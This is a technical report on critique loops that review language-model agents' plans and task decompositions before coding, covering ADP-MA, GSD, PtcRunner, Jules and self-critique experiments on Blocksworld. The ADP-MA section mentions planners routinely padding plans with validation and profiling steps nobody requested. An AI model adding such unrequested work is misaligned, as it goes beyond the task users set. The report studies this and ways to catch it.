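# Two-level critique loops for plans and task decompositions written by language models

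## How the two critics stand between a plan and the code

In a two-level critique loop, one critic reviews a language model's whole plan, and a second reviews the small steps that make up each part of it. The system starts writing code only after both reviews.

The systems that use these critique loops are language-model agents. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue or answer text. By itself, it replies and stops. An agent runs the model in a loop with an environment it can act on. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) describes that loop as perceiving the environment's state, reasoning towards a goal and executing actions, with each result feeding the next turn. For a coding agent, the environment is a set of files and a command line, an action is an edit or a command, and the result is the machine's output.

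Many agents write a plan before they act, listing in order the phases for reaching the goal. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) shows why the plan matters with the task of counting modern cities of more than 100,000 people that lie within 0.1 degrees of an ancient Roman city. A sound plan has two phases, one that matches the two lists of cities by location and one that discards the distant pairs and counts the rest. Khurana's system first drafted a plan with a single phase, a filter. Even carefully written code could not have made that plan work, because the answer depends on distances between two datasets and a filter doesn't combine them.

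A phase is too coarse to code directly, so the agent splits it into concrete steps. This is called expansion, or task decomposition. The steps for the matching phase might be to read both files, convert the coordinates to one format and join the tables. An expansion can be wrong even when the plan is right, for instance if the join needs a column that an earlier step dropped.

The critic can be a person. In GitHub's command-line coding assistant, Copilot, the model asks about scope and design, and the user reads the resulting plan in a panel before telling Copilot to start (GitHub, 2026). In a critique loop, the plan's reader is a language model prompted to find faults instead of producing a solution.

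### Why a planning fault is cheaper to fix early

The usual argument for reviewing a plan before writing code is that mistakes are easier to fix at that stage. Correcting a plan means rewriting a line or two. Once code depends on the plan, the same correction also means changing the code, the tests, and any later steps that relied on the earlier ones. GitHub makes a similar argument in its announcement of a review agent named Rubber Duck, saying that later work builds on assumptions made during planning, so by the time anyone notices a mistake, there is more to fix than the mistake itself.

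Software engineers have made a similar claim about human projects since the 1970s, that issues take more effort to resolve in later phases, but more recent evidence casts doubt on it. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation for the claim to one 1981 textbook and its related works. It also examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that issues did not take consistently or substantially more effort to resolve in later phases. All 171 projects used the same development method, which the employer of two of the researchers promotes, so the result may not hold everywhere. Still, the claim about human projects is too doubtful to use as an argument for a plan critic.

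*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,184 failed agent runs by seven models, mostly from 2025, on a benchmark of command-line tasks. For each run, annotators marked the decisive error (the one that settled the failure), the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. In half the runs, the decisive error came by turn 7 and the point of no return by about turn 12. The first sign of trouble typically came around turn 16, and the median run lasted 27 turns. In one run, a command to change directory failed silently at turn 2, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong folder before an error message at turn 23 exposed the mistake.

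Menzies and colleagues measured a different problem, the effort of resolving issues that somebody had found. In a failed agent run, the decisive error goes unresolved, and the agent often does not react to warnings. Zhao and colleagues report that 37% of failed runs responded to an error signal while recovery was still possible, compared with 92% of successful runs. For agents, the case for checking early therefore rests more on the chance that an error will never be fixed than on the effort of fixing it late.

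Errors also pass from one job to the next. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark on which coding agents keep extending the same software, agents succeeded at 70.2% of the stages that followed a success and 22.6% of those that followed a failure. Part of that gap surely exists because some projects are hard throughout. But when similar stages are grouped and each group is weighted equally, the success rates are still 72.6% after a success and 29.0% after a failure. Of the later stages that failed, 72.9% involved defects from earlier ones.

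Wang and colleagues provide the closest thing to causal evidence. They took 30 failed runs, rewrote the first decisive turn to correct a mistaken diagnosis, plan or edit, and let the agent continue from there. All 30 then succeeded. The runs came from a collection limited to failures with exactly one failing test, which favours failures with a single cause, so the result probably overstates how well one correction works in general.

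None of these three studies isolates planning faults. *FeatureArc* is about defects in code, and no plan critic would have caught the silent directory failure, which happened during execution. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) does describe planning errors separately. In command-line work, these are missing or misordered operations, which are often visible before anything runs and whose effects compound over a long run. In database work, a badly ordered plan can do irreversible damage even though each operation is valid. A reviewer who can see the task has a fair chance of catching such faults. That includes the 14.9% of decisive errors that Zhao and colleagues attribute to neglecting an explicit requirement, at least where the neglect already shows in the plan.

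### ADP-MA from data to code

The names of the two levels come from ADP-MA (Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents), a system Udayan Khurana developed at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center. It takes a plain-language request and one or more tables, and tries to build a data pipeline, a chain of Python functions that turns the tables into the answer.

Three permanent agents run it. The Orchestrator studies the data, the Architect plans and critiques, and the Monitor watches the running pipeline using fixed rules and no model calls. They leave the pipeline code to short-lived "ground agents". Khurana compares this to a database, which first makes a logical plan (what has to happen to the data) and then a physical plan (which operations will do it). The plan critic reviews something like the logical plan, and the expansion critic reviews something like the physical plan.

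Data profiling comes first. Ordinary tools detect the file format, infer the columns and compute descriptive statistics, and a language model summarizes the findings for all the later stages.

The planning model then receives this summary along with the user's goal, a description of the task, the expected output columns and the success criteria. It returns one to three phases, each with an objective and a rationale. After seeing planners routinely pad their plans with validation and profiling that nobody had asked for, Khurana added an instruction to the prompt to include only phases that the goal directly requires.

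Next comes the plan critique, or Level 1. A separate model call compares the plan with the task and checks that:

- the order of the phases respects the dependencies in the data;
- at least one phase addresses each aspect of the goal;
- no phase does work outside the stated scope;
- there are no more phases than necessary.

The critic returns an overall severity, which is NONE, MINOR, MAJOR or CRITICAL, and a list of issues. Each issue has an identifier, its own grade, the component it affects and a suggestion. Because the format is fixed, the program can put each issue into the planner's next prompt without another model to interpret it. The plan passes if its overall severity is NONE or MINOR; otherwise the planner must revise it.

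Khurana sets the grade for two of the checks in advance. Too many phases count as MAJOR, and a phase outside the scope counts as CRITICAL. No such rule covers a missing phase, which is odd, since a missing phase seems at least as likely to ruin the answer. The emphasis on extra phases seems to come from those padded early plans.

Once a plan leaves its loop, the Architect expands each phase into one to three steps. Each step specifies the type of ground agent that will carry it out (a Reader, a Transformer, a Joiner and so on), an objective, implementation hints and, where needed, the other steps it depends on. It also has a schema contract, which lists the columns the step needs and the columns it will deliver.

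The expansion critique, Level 2, checks that the decomposition into these steps is complete, that each agent type suits its objective, and that the phase has no more than three steps. It also checks that every column a step requires either exists in the original data or comes from an earlier step. In the Roman example, the critic should reject a join that needs latitudes after an earlier step has dropped them, before any Python is written.

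Coding begins only at this point. A ground agent writes a function and runs it on 10 rows, then 100, then 1,000, then the full data. If the code fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to three times by default. If the retries also fail, the system can backtrack and redo the expansion or the plan.

### The loop in pseudocode

The plan critique runs for at most ten rounds by default. Khurana also describes two optional additions. A convergence detector ends the loop when successive revisions hardly change the draft any more, and a dual-judge mode sends the plan to two independent model calls and merges their critiques. With both options included, and one function serving both levels, the loop looks like this:

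```
gate(draft, critic, reviser):
    repeat up to 10 times:
        review = critic(draft)            # option: two judges, merged
        if review.severity is NONE or MINOR:
            return draft
        new = reviser(draft, review.issues)     # MAJOR or CRITICAL
        if convergence check is on and new barely differs from draft:
            return new
        draft = new
    return draft                          # iteration cap reached

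summary = profile(data)
plan = gate(make_plan(task, summary), plan_critic, replan)
for each phase in plan:
    steps[phase] = gate(expand(phase), expansion_critic, re_expand)
write_code(steps)
```

Two of the three exits let a plan leave the loop however severe its remaining faults are. If the critic still finds a MAJOR fault in the tenth round, the planner revises once more and the result goes on to expansion without another review. The convergence exit can release a plan in the same condition. No step in the loop rejects a job outright. An optional human checkpoint pauses the system between planning and execution so that a user can approve, change or reject the plan, but after two rejections the system proceeds with the best plan it has.

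Another setting is hard to reconcile with the order of stages above. It can require all phases to be expanded before the plan-level loop exits, but in that order, expansion starts only after the loop ends.

The pseudocode uses one function for both levels because Khurana writes that they share the same exit logic. The paper's Algorithm 1 shows the loop only for the plan. In an earlier version of the paper, which predates the benchmark results, the algorithm has one line for the expansion (critique it, and revise if needed). A later version drops that line, though Khurana still describes critique at both levels in the prose. The earlier version contains the two lists of checks, the cap of ten, the optional exits, the human checkpoint and the history of how Khurana tuned the prompts by hand. The later version has the results, on 556 tasks from four benchmarks, and an ablation in which ADP-MA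 did better on simple database queries without critique.

It is hard to tell how much the expansion critic contributed to those results. One pass through every stage, with a one-phase plan and a single round of critique at each level, takes six model calls: summary, plan, plan critique, expansion, expansion critique and code. Depending on the model, the average was between 3.4 and 7.9 calls per task on DA-Code, a data-science coding benchmark, and between 4.1 and 6.1 on the database tasks. Either the counts leave some calls out or many runs skipped a stage. In both cases, runs cannot have reached the cap of ten rounds very often, and the benchmarks are weak evidence for the second level of critique.

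### Self-critique, outside checks and code review

In Algorithm 1 the Architect writes the plan, critiques it and revises it. The critique is a separate call with its own instructions, but it is still self-critique because it goes to the same model and nothing outside that model checks the verdict. Users can assign different models to planning and coding, but the planning model still does the critique. The dual-judge mode helps little if both calls go to the same model. Two readings may catch a careless slip, but GitHub argues that a model reviewing its own work has the blind spots of its own training, and a second call would share them. GitHub therefore takes Rubber Duck from a different model family than the agent it reviews.

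An external verifier is a program outside the language model that checks a plan against exact rules. PtcRunner, a programming library with its own plan critic, separates this kind of check from review by a model. Its static analysis looks for structural faults, such as circular dependencies between tasks, and a model handles whatever requires an understanding of intent. ADP-MA could split its checks in the same way. Khurana has the expansion critic count the steps in a phase and check whether an earlier step supplies a column, but a program could do the first with arithmetic and the second with a lookup.

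ADP-MA's nearest equivalent to an outside check is the Monitor, which pauses a run when a step loses more than 90% of its rows and raises a warning when the row count grows more than fivefold. In one astronomy task, it caught a faulty merge that had inflated a table 260-fold without producing an error message. But the Monitor inspects data only after code has run, so it can detect the consequences of a bad plan without checking the plan.

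Exact rules can also miss a bad plan. The one-phase filter in the Roman task has no circular dependencies and nothing in the wrong order, so a structural verifier would pass it. Only a reviewer that understands the question is about distances could reject it.

Google has given its coding agent Jules separate critics for finished code and for plans. Korevec, Hassen and Zhang (2025), in *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally*, introduced a critic that reads the completed patch, flags faults and returns the patch to Jules, several times if necessary. Five months later Google added the critic for plans. According to Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026), it reviews every plan that goes ahead without human approval, before Jules executes any code, and cuts the task failure rate by 9.5%. Google does not explain how it measured this figure or say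 whether the reduction is relative or in percentage points.

A reviewer of finished code can read it line by line and run it, while a plan critic has nothing to run and must predict what the plan would lead to. GitHub reports that Rubber Duck caught a loop that overwrote the same dictionary key on every pass and so dropped three of four search categories, a fault that no plan would have shown. It also caught a proposed scheduler that would have started and exited at once without running a single job, which a careful reader might have spotted in a good plan. GitHub therefore has Copilot seek reviews after the plan, after a complex implementation, and after the tests are written but before they run. It expects the plan review to bring the biggest gains, but the benchmark scores it published are for Rubber Duck as a whole and do not separate the three reviews.

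## What each critic should check

A model told only to find faults in a plan has to choose its own criteria, and it may report a matter of taste as an error. A checklist sets the criteria in advance. The two critics need different lists because the plan critic mainly checks whether the plan would give users what they asked for, while the expansion critic checks whether each step can work with the input it receives.

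Take an invented task. A company wants its net revenue per region and month, with refunds excluded. Its orders table has the customer, date, amount and status of each order, and its customers table lists every customer once, with a region. A planning model produces this draft:

```
1. Load the orders and customers tables.
2. Sum the order amounts into net revenue by customer and month.
3. Join the regions and add up the customer totals by region and month.
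4. Draw a chart of revenue by region.
```

### Checking the plan against the task

The plan critic's list is close to the one in ADP-MA. It should confirm that:

- the phases together cover every part of the goal;
- each phase comes after the phases whose results it needs;
- no phase does work the user did not ask for;
- the plan has no phase it could do without.

Coverage is probably the hardest of these to check, because the critic has to notice something that isn't there. In *Agent-Oriented Planning in Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) first told the planner to be complete and avoid redundancy, but more than 15% of the questions still led to incomplete or redundant plans. They then added a detector, a model that extracts every key element and requirement from the question and matches each one against the subtasks. On 292 questions that mix searching with arithmetic, their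 system answered 43.7% correctly with the detector and 36.6% without it. The detector also looks for duplicate subtasks and missing dependencies, so we can't attribute the whole gain to checking coverage. The model was also GPT-4o, which is old by now.

This method gives four requirements for the revenue task: revenue totals, no refunds, a split by region and a split by month. A critic that checks them one at a time will find that no phase uses the status column. The word "net" in phase 2 makes this gap easy to miss.

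GSD, a planning and execution workflow for coding agents, has a plan checker designed to catch plans that include the expected tasks but would still miss the goal. Its documentation, *Plan Checker Agent*, gives the example of a plan that has a task to create a login endpoint but omits password hashing, so it would not achieve secure authentication. The checker therefore starts with what must be true when the work is finished, then looks for the tasks that would make it true. These truths must be stated in terms a user could observe, so "passwords are secure" is acceptable but the name of an installed password library is not.

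To check scope, the critic traces each phase back to the requirements. The chart serves none of them. Loading the tables serves none directly either, but later phases need it. A needless phase is a slightly different fault, because it is aimed at the goal but contributes nothing, like sorting the orders before adding them up. GSD also compares the plan with the user's earlier decisions. It rejects a table layout if the user chose cards, and a search function if the user postponed search. To do this, a critic must see those decisions as well as the final request.

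For the draft above, a plan critic might return these findings:

A critic should check that the plan covers every requirement of the task. For example, suppose the task excludes refunds, but phase 2 of the plan sums every order and no phase uses the status column. The critique should identify phase 2 as the location of the problem, cite this evidence, and propose removing refunded orders before the sum.

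- id: P2
  check: scope
  location: phase 4
  evidence: The task is to calculate revenue. It includes no chart.
  fix: Delete phase 4.

- id: P3
  check: order
  location: phases 2 and 3
  evidence: The plan sums the orders before joining the regions.
  fix: Join first, then sum.
```

P3 is a false alarm. Suppose the North region had three orders in March. Customer A placed one for 100 and one for 50, which was later refunded, and customer B placed one for 80. The right answer is 180, but the draft gives 230 because it counts the refunded order. With that order excluded, summing by customer first gives 100 and 80, which add up to 180, the same total as joining first. The totals always match because each order has one customer and one month, and each customer has one region.

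The evidence field helps to expose the mistake. In P1, it contains a requirement and the part of the plan that breaks it. In P3, it describes the plan accurately but includes no requirement and no wrong result. A prompt can require each finding to identify both the relevant part of the plan and the requirement it breaks or the wrong result it causes, and tell the critic to drop any finding that lacks either. Similarly, when a plan contradicts a user's decision, a GSD finding quotes the decision and the conflicting action in separate fields. Issues from PtcRunner's PlanCritic have a category, a task identifier, a message and a recommendation, but no evidence field, so any evidence has to go in the message.

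Examples in the prompt can also teach a critic what not to flag. *Plan-Checker Few-Shot Examples*, a GSD file of good and bad reviews, includes a false alarm in which the checker suggested splitting a plan with three tasks, although GSD allows three. According to the file, the suggestion came from a personal preference for smaller plans, and such findings waste the planner's time and erode trust in the checker.

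After the critique, the planner returns a sound plan:

```
1. Load the orders and customers tables.
2. Remove refunded orders.
3. Join the regions and sum revenue by region and month.
```

It has followed P3 as well, which was unnecessary but does no harm here.

### Working from a specification

The revenue task fits in one sentence, so the critic can extract the requirements as it checks. For a large program, the critic needs a list of requirements prepared in advance. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had coding agents rebuild ten Linux utilities in C from their manuals. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and could not look at the original source code or run the original programs.

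Before any design work, an agent turned the manual into a feature checklist with one entry for each documented behaviour, and derived tests from it. In the design stage, another agent described the architecture in one document, including the main components, data structures and error behaviour. It also wrote an implementation plan that named the modules and recorded every place where the manual omitted a detail or was ambiguous. A human operator settled those cases, and the decisions went into the plan.

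A critic then compared both documents with the manual and the feature checklist. It looked for uncovered requirements, contradictions with the manual and weak design choices. The design agent revised the documents until the critic found no further issues. Shafique and colleagues report that the designs rarely needed major revision, but they did not run the workflow without the critic, so it's hard to say how much the critic contributed to this.

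Many ambiguities still came to light only during coding, when features interacted. In `less`, a program for paging through text, the plan listed incremental scrolling as necessary for several options, but the agents never implemented it. The finished program accepted those options, but they had no effect. No plan critic could have prevented this, because the plan was correct.

The record of ambiguities is worth adopting even for small jobs. The revenue task, for example, doesn't specify how to handle a partly refunded order or a customer whose region is blank. If a critic reports these gaps as faults, the planner has to guess how to fill them, so it is better to raise them as questions for the user.

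One of the study's false alarms also supports asking for evidence, although it came from an audit of finished code. The auditing agent concluded that `grep`, a text-search program, should reject a negative limit on the number of matching lines, but the manual says a negative limit means no limit. The coding agent made the change, and the next auditor reread the manual and reversed it. The first auditor might have noticed the mistake if it had been required to quote the manual.

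### Checking the steps

Once the plan has passed, the expansion critic should confirm that:

- every step will have the inputs it needs when it runs;
- each step has a suitable tool or agent;
- each step comes with a way to verify its result;
- no two steps that run in parallel edit the same file;
- the number of steps stays within a set limit.

*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed version of the first two checks for agents that call tools. Its verifier, a language model, checks whether each tool exists and accepts the planned arguments. It also checks whether every value comes from the prompt, the starting state or an earlier step, and whether the plan collects information before using it. Finally, it looks for unmet preconditions, such as a missing authorization, and for changes that conflict with the state at that point, such as an update to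 an object that doesn't exist. When a plan fails, the verifier reports the earliest faulty step, the check it failed and, where possible, the information needed to repair it.

Rezaeian and colleagues compared agents that followed checked and unchecked plans on 200 tasks from each of two benchmarks, BFCL v3 and ToolSandbox. With GPT-5.4, checking the plans raised the share of runs in which every tool call could be executed from 47% to 94% on BFCL v3 and from 48% to 94% on ToolSandbox. But the agents completed no more tasks. Their success rate stayed at 94% on BFCL v3, and on ToolSandbox it was 63% with the check and 69% without, a difference within the margin of error. Agents with unchecked plans often made a call that failed, then recovered. The checklist is therefore most useful where a failed call does harm, for instance when it triggers a payment.

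On 164 airline and retail service tasks, the check brought no clear benefit. In a paired test with GPT-5.4 as the verifier, the share of fully executable runs changed by 0.6 percentage points (confidence interval −1.8 to 3.0), while the check added about 40,700 tokens and 177 seconds. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that plans in these tasks may become outdated as the customer replies and the situation changes.

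A tool can be the wrong choice even if it exists and accepts the arguments. Li and colleagues describe a step that asks a search agent for the melting points of tin and copper. The agent may do badly with two subjects in one query, so the planner should split the step. Under their rule, each subtask must have at least one agent that can complete it alone. To apply this rule without running every agent, they trained a small model that uses an agent's description and the subtask's wording to predict how well the agent would do.

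#### Tests that can fail

GSD requires an ordinary coding task to list its files, a specific action, a verification command and a condition for being done. "Implement auth" fails because the agent that carries out the task can't tell what to build. *Plan-Checker Few-Shot Examples* also shows a bad review that passed two useless verification fields. One was empty, and the other only printed "done", which succeeds whatever state the code is in.

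The same weakness appeared in the Linux study. Some of the agents' tests checked that a program accepted an option but not that the option did anything. Eleven options in `less` still had no effect after four rounds of audit and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. For each test, the expansion critic should identify what wrong result would make it fail.

A good test for the last step of the revenue task compares the total across all regions and months with the sum of the non-refunded orders in the original file. It would catch a forgotten refund filter or a join that silently drops customers without a region.

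The planner can write such tests along with the steps. The planner in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) names every subtask's inputs and outputs and generates functions to verify the result. In PtcRunner's *Meta Planner*, a task that fetches a share price can have a one-line test that the price is above zero, and a failed test can return a diagnosis for the next attempt. If the planner writes an invalid test, PtcRunner can remove it with a warning and run the plan without it. A critic's check for missing tests should therefore come after invalid tests are removed.

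#### Parallel steps and size limits

Parallel steps can overwrite each other's work. GSD sorts its plans into "waves", and the plans in a wave run at the same time. In one of its example findings, two plans that are each fine alone modify the same file in the same wave. The proposed fix is to run one after the other or merge the changes into a single plan.

A GSD "plan" is small, closer to what this report calls an expansion. Each plan should have two or three tasks. The checker warns at four tasks and blocks the plan at five or more, and it also blocks plans at 15 files. These limits exist because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. GSD's documentation says quality degrades with five or more tasks but gives no measurements, so the numbers are only a starting point for other systems.

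PtcRunner's PlanCritic checks for another way a plan can overfill the context window. When several tasks run in parallel, a later task may receive all their results at once. The remedy is a "synthesis gate", a task that consolidates the results first, and the critic reports plans that lack one. It also checks for tasks that depend on data that may not exist, and for "optimism bias", meaning the wrong error handling for unreliable operations. One example might be a plan that abandons the whole job after one failed web request.

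### What a program can check

Most of the items on both lists have a part that a program can check and a part that needs judgement:

| Check | What a program can establish | What needs a model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal coverage | Some phase claims each numbered requirement | Whether the phase really meets it |
| Scope | Which phases claim no requirement | Whether the plan needs them anyway |
| Order | Dependencies exist and form no circle | Whether the planner left out a dependency |
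| Inputs | Earlier steps deliver every listed column | Whether a step uses columns it does not list |
| Tool or agent | It exists, and its required settings are present | Whether it suits the job |
| Verification | A test exists and is valid code | Whether a wrong result would make it fail |
| Parallel edits | No two parallel steps list the same file | Whether a step will edit unlisted files |
| Size | The number of steps and files | Whether the division makes sense |

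Broadly, the program checks what the planner has declared, and the model checks whether the declarations are true. Requiring the planner to declare more lets the program check more. GSD numbers its requirements and has each plan list the ones it covers, so a program can find unclaimed requirements with a simple lookup. The first revenue draft could still pass that lookup if phase 2 listed the refund requirement as covered because of the word "net".

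PtcRunner's program-only validation catches circular dependencies, duplicate task identifiers, and references to tasks or agents that don't exist. *PlanCompiler* (Harikumar, 2026) runs seven such checks on data pipelines built from a fixed set of components. One looks for orphans, which are steps connected to nothing else, and another checks that each step's output type matches the next step's input type.

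Harikumar also shows how a small change to the plan format can let a program detect a fault. A sorting component originally had a default direction, so a plan that omitted descending order produced a wrongly ordered file without any error. He made the direction compulsory, which let the validator catch the omission. But the validator checks only that a setting is present, so a filter with a nonsensical condition still passes. The planner also sometimes grouped data through a component that accepts free-form database queries, where the checks could not detect that the output would lack a required column.

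A program can follow the dependency links in a plan, but it can't tell from the links alone that one is missing. *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (2026) uses a model to check whether a step has left out a dependency and whether any step fails to contribute to the final step. A program could do much of the second check by tracing the declared links back from the final step.

The dropped column needs no judgement at all. Suppose the planner expands the revised revenue plan like this:

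| Step | Takes input from | Columns needed | Columns delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Read orders | orders file | customer, date, amount | customer, date, amount |
| 1.2 Read customers | customers file | customer, region | customer, region |
| 2.1 Remove refunded orders | 1.1 | customer, date, amount, status | customer, date, amount |
| 3.1 Join regions | 2.1, 1.2 | customer, date, amount, region | date, amount, region |
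| 3.2 Sum by region and month | 3.1 | date, amount, region | region, month, revenue |

A program goes through the steps in order of dependency. For each one, it collects the columns that the step's inputs deliver and subtracts them from the columns the step needs. Anything left over is a fault. At step 2.1, `status` is left over:

```
- id: E1
  check: inputs available
  location: step 2.1; the cause is in step 1.1
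  evidence: Step 2.1 needs status. Step 1.1 delivers only
            customer, date and amount.
  fix: Keep status in step 1.1.
```

The fault runs across two phases, so a critic that sees only the expansion of phase 2 can't find it. The program must compare each step with what its inputs deliver, not with the original tables. *Agentic DAG-Orchestrated Planner Framework for Multi-Modal, Multi-Hop Question Answering* (D B, Kesarwani and colleagues, 2026) describes a column check for its system, A.DOT, that reports an error only if a column is in neither the database schema nor the partial results. That rule would let this expansion through because `status` is in the schema. It may do less harm in A.DOT, where each step queries a data source afresh. Khurana saw the problem in a variant of ADP-MA whose agents received only the original schema and missed changes made upstream.

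If step 2.1 had not listed `status` among its needs, the result of the subtraction would have been empty. A model would then have had to infer from the words "remove refunded orders" that the step uses that column.

### Why the program should run first

A program gives the same answer every time and needs no model call. For the rules it covers, its reliability also doesn't depend on the planner's. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) illustrates this with Blocksworld, a standard planning problem about stacking blocks. A validator approves a plan only if it follows the rules and reaches the goal, so the robot executes only valid plans, however often GPT-4 proposes invalid ones.

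Few jobs have rules as complete as Blocksworld's, and a structural check would pass both the first revenue draft and the one-phase filter in the Roman task. The model should therefore review any plan that passes the program's checks before the plan is accepted.

Running the model's check before the program's can waste the model's work. If a plan refers to a step that doesn't exist, the planner will have to change it, and the model's critique of the old version may no longer apply. PlanCompiler's validator orders its own checks for a similar reason. It stops at once if a component is missing, because its later checks assume that the components exist. GSD's checker runs a script on each plan's structure before the model considers coverage. The program should run again after every revision, since a planner that fixes a missing filter can easily break a dependency.

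When the checks don't depend on one another, it is better to report all the faults together, so that the planner can correct several in one round. The validator in *SPIN* (2026), a planning system for industrial tasks, checks that every step has four labelled lines: the task, the agent, the dependencies and the expected output. After finding a fault, it continues if it can and returns a readable list of errors, which the system can use to trigger a repair.

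Checking plans without repairing them may be worse than not checking them at all. D B and colleagues tested A.DOT on 500 questions that required both tables and text. The complete system, which checks plans with a program and a model and then repairs them, answered 71.8% correctly. It answered 67.9% correctly with neither checks nor repair, and 60.0% with checks alone. Accuracy was lowest with checks alone because the system stopped whenever it found an issue, and some of the plans it stopped would evidently have produced the right answer. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the program's checks from that of the model's, but issues found by either need to go back to a planner that can fix them.

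## Whether a model can judge its own plans

A structural check can't determine whether a plan answers the question, so a model has to judge that. In ADP-MA, the model that wrote the plan also judges it. Researchers have tested this kind of self-critique mostly on formal puzzles, where a program can establish whether the critic was right. Their results conflict. In 2023, GPT-4 gained little from critiquing its own plans, but in 2025 Google DeepMind reported large gains with an October 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models account for part of the difference, but a surprising amount comes from how the researchers told the critic to check the plans.

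### Blocksworld and its preconditions

Most of the evidence comes from Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time until the stacks match a given goal. The hand can pick a block up from the table, put it down there, unstack it from another block or stack it on one. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the hand can perform it. To pick up a block, the hand must be empty and the block must be on the table with nothing on top of it. Each action also has effects, which are the facts it changes.

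A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when that action is taken and the goal is true at the end. The program VAL checks this by following the plan one action at a time. It reads problems in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a formal notation for actions, preconditions and effects.

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, print a run that shows the kind of mistake a critic has to catch. With letters for the blocks, E starts on B, B on A and A on D, while C and D are on the table. The goal is to have C on B, B on E and A on D. The model's first plan began:

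```
1. Unstack E from B.
2. Put E on the table.
3. Unstack B from A.
4. Put B on the table.
5. Pick up C.
6. Stack C on B.
7. Pick up E.
8. Stack E on C.
9. Pick up B.
```

Step 9 is impossible because C is on top of B. The same model, acting as critic, found the failing step and gave that reason, but it also said falsely that B was not on the table, where step 4 had put it. Two more plans failed before the critic approved one. Six steps are enough, because after step 3 the hand can stack B on E, pick up C and stack it on B.

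### GPT-4 as planner and critic

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems written in ordinary English. The planning prompt included one solved example. A separate prompt gave GPT-4 the rules, the problem and the plan, and told it to verify the plan and explain any faults. The loop ended when GPT-4 approved a plan or after 15 rounds, and VAL then checked the final plan. For comparison, the researchers also ran GPT-4 once without critique and ran the loop with VAL as the critic.

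| Critic | Correct final plans, out of 100 | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 | 55 | 3.48 |
| VAL | 88 | 4.18 |

Self-critique added 15 correct plans and the external verifier added 48. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that the critic may not be responsible for all 15, because the loop also gives the planner more attempts.

GPT-4 approved 92 of the 100 final plans, but 38 of the approved plans were flawed, so a system that started coding on GPT-4's approval would have used a flawed plan about 41% of the time.

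The level of detail in the feedback mattered less than whether the verdict was correct. When VAL reported only that a plan was wrong, 37 of 50 problems ended in a correct plan. This rose to 43 when VAL reported the first error, and was also 43 when it reported every error.

### How the stopping rule distorts the error rate

GPT-4 had approved 38 of the 45 final plans that were flawed, or 84%. Rates measured on final plans overstate false acceptance, the approval of a flawed plan, in each round. The loop stops as soon as the critic accepts a plan and usually replaces a plan that the critic rejects, so the final plans include every flawed plan it accepted but only some of those it rejected.

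At an average of 3.48 rounds for each of the 100 problems, GPT-4 judged about 348 plans, accepting 92 and rejecting about 256. If the eight problems without an accepted plan ran for all 15 rounds, they used 120 of those rounds. The other 92 problems then averaged about 2.5 rounds each, so GPT-4 typically rejected one or two plans before it accepted one.

Valmeekam and colleagues don't report how many of the rejected plans were correct, but the totals put GPT-4's rate of accepting flawed plans between 13% and 84% per round. The rate is 13% (38 of 293) if all the plans rejected in earlier rounds were flawed, and the original 84% if all of them were correct.

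Even the lowest rate, 13%, could produce results like those in the experiment. Suppose the planner never finds a correct plan and the critic accepts each flawed plan with that probability, independently of the others. The chance that it accepts one within 15 rounds is 1 − 0.87¹⁵, or about 88%. The rate per round is the fairer measure of the critic, but users receive the final plan, so the 38 bad approvals still matter to them.

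In a later experiment, the same group had GPT-4 judge 500 Blocksworld plans outside the loop (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*). It accepted 64 of the 345 flawed plans (19%) and rejected 24 of the 155 correct ones (15%). However, 100 of the flawed plans were random sequences of actions, and GPT-4 rejected all of them.

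GPT-4's own plans were harder for it to judge. It accepted 17 of 45 flawed ones (38%), according to a breakdown by type of plan. That is well below 84%, but the two experiments also used different prompts. The 38% may also be too low, because the breakdown adds up to only 49 false acceptances, not 64.

GPT-4 was much worse at explaining faults in its plans than at noticing them. Forty of its plans contained an impossible action. It rejected 25 of these but never correctly identified the first impossible action and its unmet preconditions, so a planner that followed its critiques would repair the wrong thing.

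### Self-critique on other puzzles

Stechly and colleagues also ran the full loop on 100 problems from each of four sets. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it must colour a set of points so that no two linked points share a colour. The third set was Blocksworld, and the fourth was Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules but misleading names, such as "succumb" for putting down a block. GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds, and its prompt included all its earlier attempts and the critiques of them.

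The last column of this table shows a simpler method without critique. The researchers sent GPT-4 the same prompt up to 15 times, stopping once an external verifier found a correct answer.

| Correct answers (%) | One attempt | Self-critique | Verifier names the first error | Repeated prompt, verifier selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
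| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

Self-critique helped only in Blocksworld. In graph colouring, it made results worse, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. When Stechly and colleagues tested the critic separately, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. In the loop, it would discard a correct answer, continue to the maximum number of rounds and finish with a worse one. It also rejected 100 of 103 correct plans in Mystery Blocksworld.

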